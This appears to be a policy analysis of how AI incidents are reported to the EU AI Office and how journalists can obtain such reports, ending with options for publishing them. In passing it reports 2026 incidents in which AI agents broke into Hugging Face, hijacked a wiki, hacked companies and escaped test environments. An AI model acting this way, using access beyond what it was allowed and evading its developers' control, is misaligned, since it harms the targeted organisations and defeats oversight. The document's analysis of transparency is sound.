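Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* write a Model Report for each model, explaining why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. The AI Office receives the full report. The public gets at most a summary, because Measure 10.2 requires publication only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, an earlier one.

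An incident can still appear in these summaries, because the duty to publish them also covers updates to the Model Report. If an incident materially undermines the provider's reasons for accepting the risks, the provider must update the report. It must then give the AI Office the new version, with a log of what changed and why, normally within five business days of approving the update.

Developers may also have to update their reports after a near miss, or after an incident involving a similar model, even another company's. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could therefore have obliged Anthropic to revise its own reports. This duty is broader than the duty to report incidents, and the updates could in principle show the public how several developers responded to one failure.

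Readers of the public version may not recognise the incident. That version needs only "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment and the safeguards, and the Code does not say it must include the log of changes. For example, a provider could write that it has strengthened the isolation of its test environments without saying what escaped from them.

### How to request a report

A journalist or researcher can request the report itself under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. The law covers documents the Commission has received as well as those it has written, so it applies to providers' reports to the AI Office and to notices from national authorities. A report that only a national authority holds falls under that country's freedom of information law.

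Any EU citizen or resident can request a document from the Commission in writing without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15. It normally consults the company if it is unclear whether the document can be released. After a refusal, the applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider, under the same time limits, so a final refusal can take about three months. The applicant can then sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot overrule the Commission.

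The Commission could invoke several exceptions:

- **Public security and international relations.** If disclosure would undermine these, the Commission must refuse, however strong the public interest.
- **Privacy.** This is also absolute, but the Commission can usually protect victims and employees by removing their names.
- **Commercial interests.** The Commission must refuse unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.
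- **Inspections, investigations and audits.** The same test applies. This exception is probably the Commission's best argument while the AI Office is still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **Unfinished decisions.** The Commission can withhold documents if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, again subject to the test.

Under the public-interest test, the Commission weighs the harm of disclosure against the benefit to the public. Applicants must explain that benefit, and EU courts usually expect something more specific than the general value of transparency. An applicant might argue that other organisations need to know how OpenAI's agents operated so they can check whether the agents attacked them too. But those technical details might also help hackers, and the security exception has no public-interest test. The applicant would do better to ask for the date, the affected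 parties and the corrective measures, because the Commission must release any part of a document that no exception covers.

If an incident released pollution, access should be easier. Under a separate EU regulation on environmental information, the public interest in disclosing information about emissions automatically outweighs a company's commercial interests, but not the need to protect an investigation.

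No request for any of the 2026 incident reports appears to be on public record. The closest precedent is a journalist's request for the first risk assessment that X, formerly Twitter, submitted under the Digital Services Act. The Commission received the assessment on 14 September 2023, and the journalist asked for it twelve days later, according to the European Ombudsman. The Commission refused, and a year later the Ombudsman was still asking to see the file.

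The dispute was about whether the Commission had to examine the report at all. EU courts let it presume that whole categories of documents, such as files on mergers and state aid, are confidential. Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access* explains that the Ombudswoman found it unreasonable to apply such a presumption to X's report. X had published a redacted version, but she recommended that the Commission make its own assessment, give the widest possible access and explain any refusal, even for passages that X had removed.

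The Commission could argue that AI incident reports differ from platforms' risk assessments, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish those assessments eventually, whereas the AI Act has no such rule for incidents. Refusing access without reading the document would still be risky. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application* (2026) again found maladministration, this time over documents about a mining company's application. A patient applicant has a reasonable chance of getting part of an incident report, but probably long after the incident was in the news.

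### Who told the public in 2026

None of the best-known incidents of 2026 became public through an authority in the EU. The table lists who first made each one public and what the Commission has confirmed about it.

| Incident | Who told the public first | What the Commission has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | The victim, which did not yet know whose agent was responsible | That OpenAI had informed it |
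| Anthropic's models in three outside organisations | The company | That Anthropic had informed it |
| German-language website | Outside researchers | That it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but not when |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | That the AI Office knew of the incident and had no formal report |
| Gemini's hacking of three companies | The press | Nothing publicly known |
| Australian health statistics portal | Unclear. OpenAI first emailed the Australian government | Nothing publicly known |

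GovAI found the same pattern across recent incidents, which the public had learned of only from independent researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Companies sometimes disclosed a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI published a technical report on Hugging Face and let in an outside investigator, while Anthropic published a detailed account of its own incidents, as Fischer and Presta describe. In mid-September, OpenAI also disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster, according to Euractiv.

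The Commission mostly confirmed what others had already revealed, and it was Euronews that named the companies the Commission had questioned. Such caution is normal during an investigation, but it leaves outsiders unable to answer simple questions.

One such question is whether OpenAI filed a report about the German-language website. The Brussels Times, in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), written with Belga, understood the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, to have confirmed that it did. Reuters, whose story The Next Web relays in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, understood him the same way. Euractiv says OpenAI did not file one, and links to its own article on what seem to be the same remarks.

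Two news agencies now contradict Euractiv's version, which looked stronger when only the Belga story did, so it now seems somewhat more likely that OpenAI did file a report. A public list with one line per report would show whether it did.

Regnier also declined to say when the report arrived. The Next Web points out that compliance with the Act's standard of "without undue delay" depends on that date. The incident happened in the spring, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about it weeks before the company spoke publicly.

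### The arguments for and against publication

The simplest argument for publication is accountability. If nobody outside the Commission knows when a report arrived or what the company promised to fix, nobody can tell whether the company kept its promise or whether the AI Office did its job. Publication would also let outsiders correct a report. Researchers found the activity at RubyGems and on the German-language website, and they might notice if a company's account left something out.

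Other developers could learn from published reports too. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share information privately on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement works in practice. The agreement also does little for a small company outside the forum that builds hiring software.

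The best argument against publication is that companies would write worse reports. A provider that expects journalists to read its root cause analysis will let its lawyers edit it, and the AI Office would lose candid detail it needs. In borderline cases, the provider might decide it does not have to report. Security is also a serious concern, since a good report on an escape explains how to repeat it. Trade secrets seem a weaker objection, because a company can usually describe a failure without revealing how it trains its models.

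These objections are much stronger against publishing full reports than against publishing only the model, the type of harm, and the dates of the incident and the report. The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that companies can publish far more than this once they have fixed the immediate problem.

### What a middle course would need

The Commission or a national authority could publish yearly counts of incident reports without a new law. Article 78 would not prevent this, because a total reveals no trade secret. Making the counts compulsory would require an amendment to the Act. Lawmakers could copy DORA, under which the EU's financial supervisors report every year on major IT incidents in anonymised and aggregated form, including their number, nature, effects and costs.

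Authorities can also publish **anonymised summaries** now, as long as they remove confidential details. These would work well for high-risk systems, which may have thousands of providers. Without identifying the maker, a summary could explain why a CV-screening tool rejected older applicants. Anonymity is much harder for the most capable models, because few companies make them. Readers would recognise an unnamed developer whose agents had hacked a platform for AI models.

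Short public notices that name the company would suit those models better. The Commission's spokespeople already confirm some reports when journalists ask, so publishing notices systematically would be a small step, with a delay where security or an investigation requires it. The notice should state that a report is not a finding of wrongdoing, because otherwise the companies that report most readily would look the most dangerous.

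The Commission could start this as a practice, but a company might object that the existence of its report is confidential. An express power would be safer. One model is the NIS2 Directive, which lets authorities inform the public of a significant cybersecurity incident, or require the company to do so, when public awareness is necessary or disclosure is otherwise in the public interest. Adding such a power to the AI Act would take a vote of the Parliament and the Council. A new commitment in the Code to publish a summary of each incident would probably be quicker, but it would bind only the companies that chose to sign.
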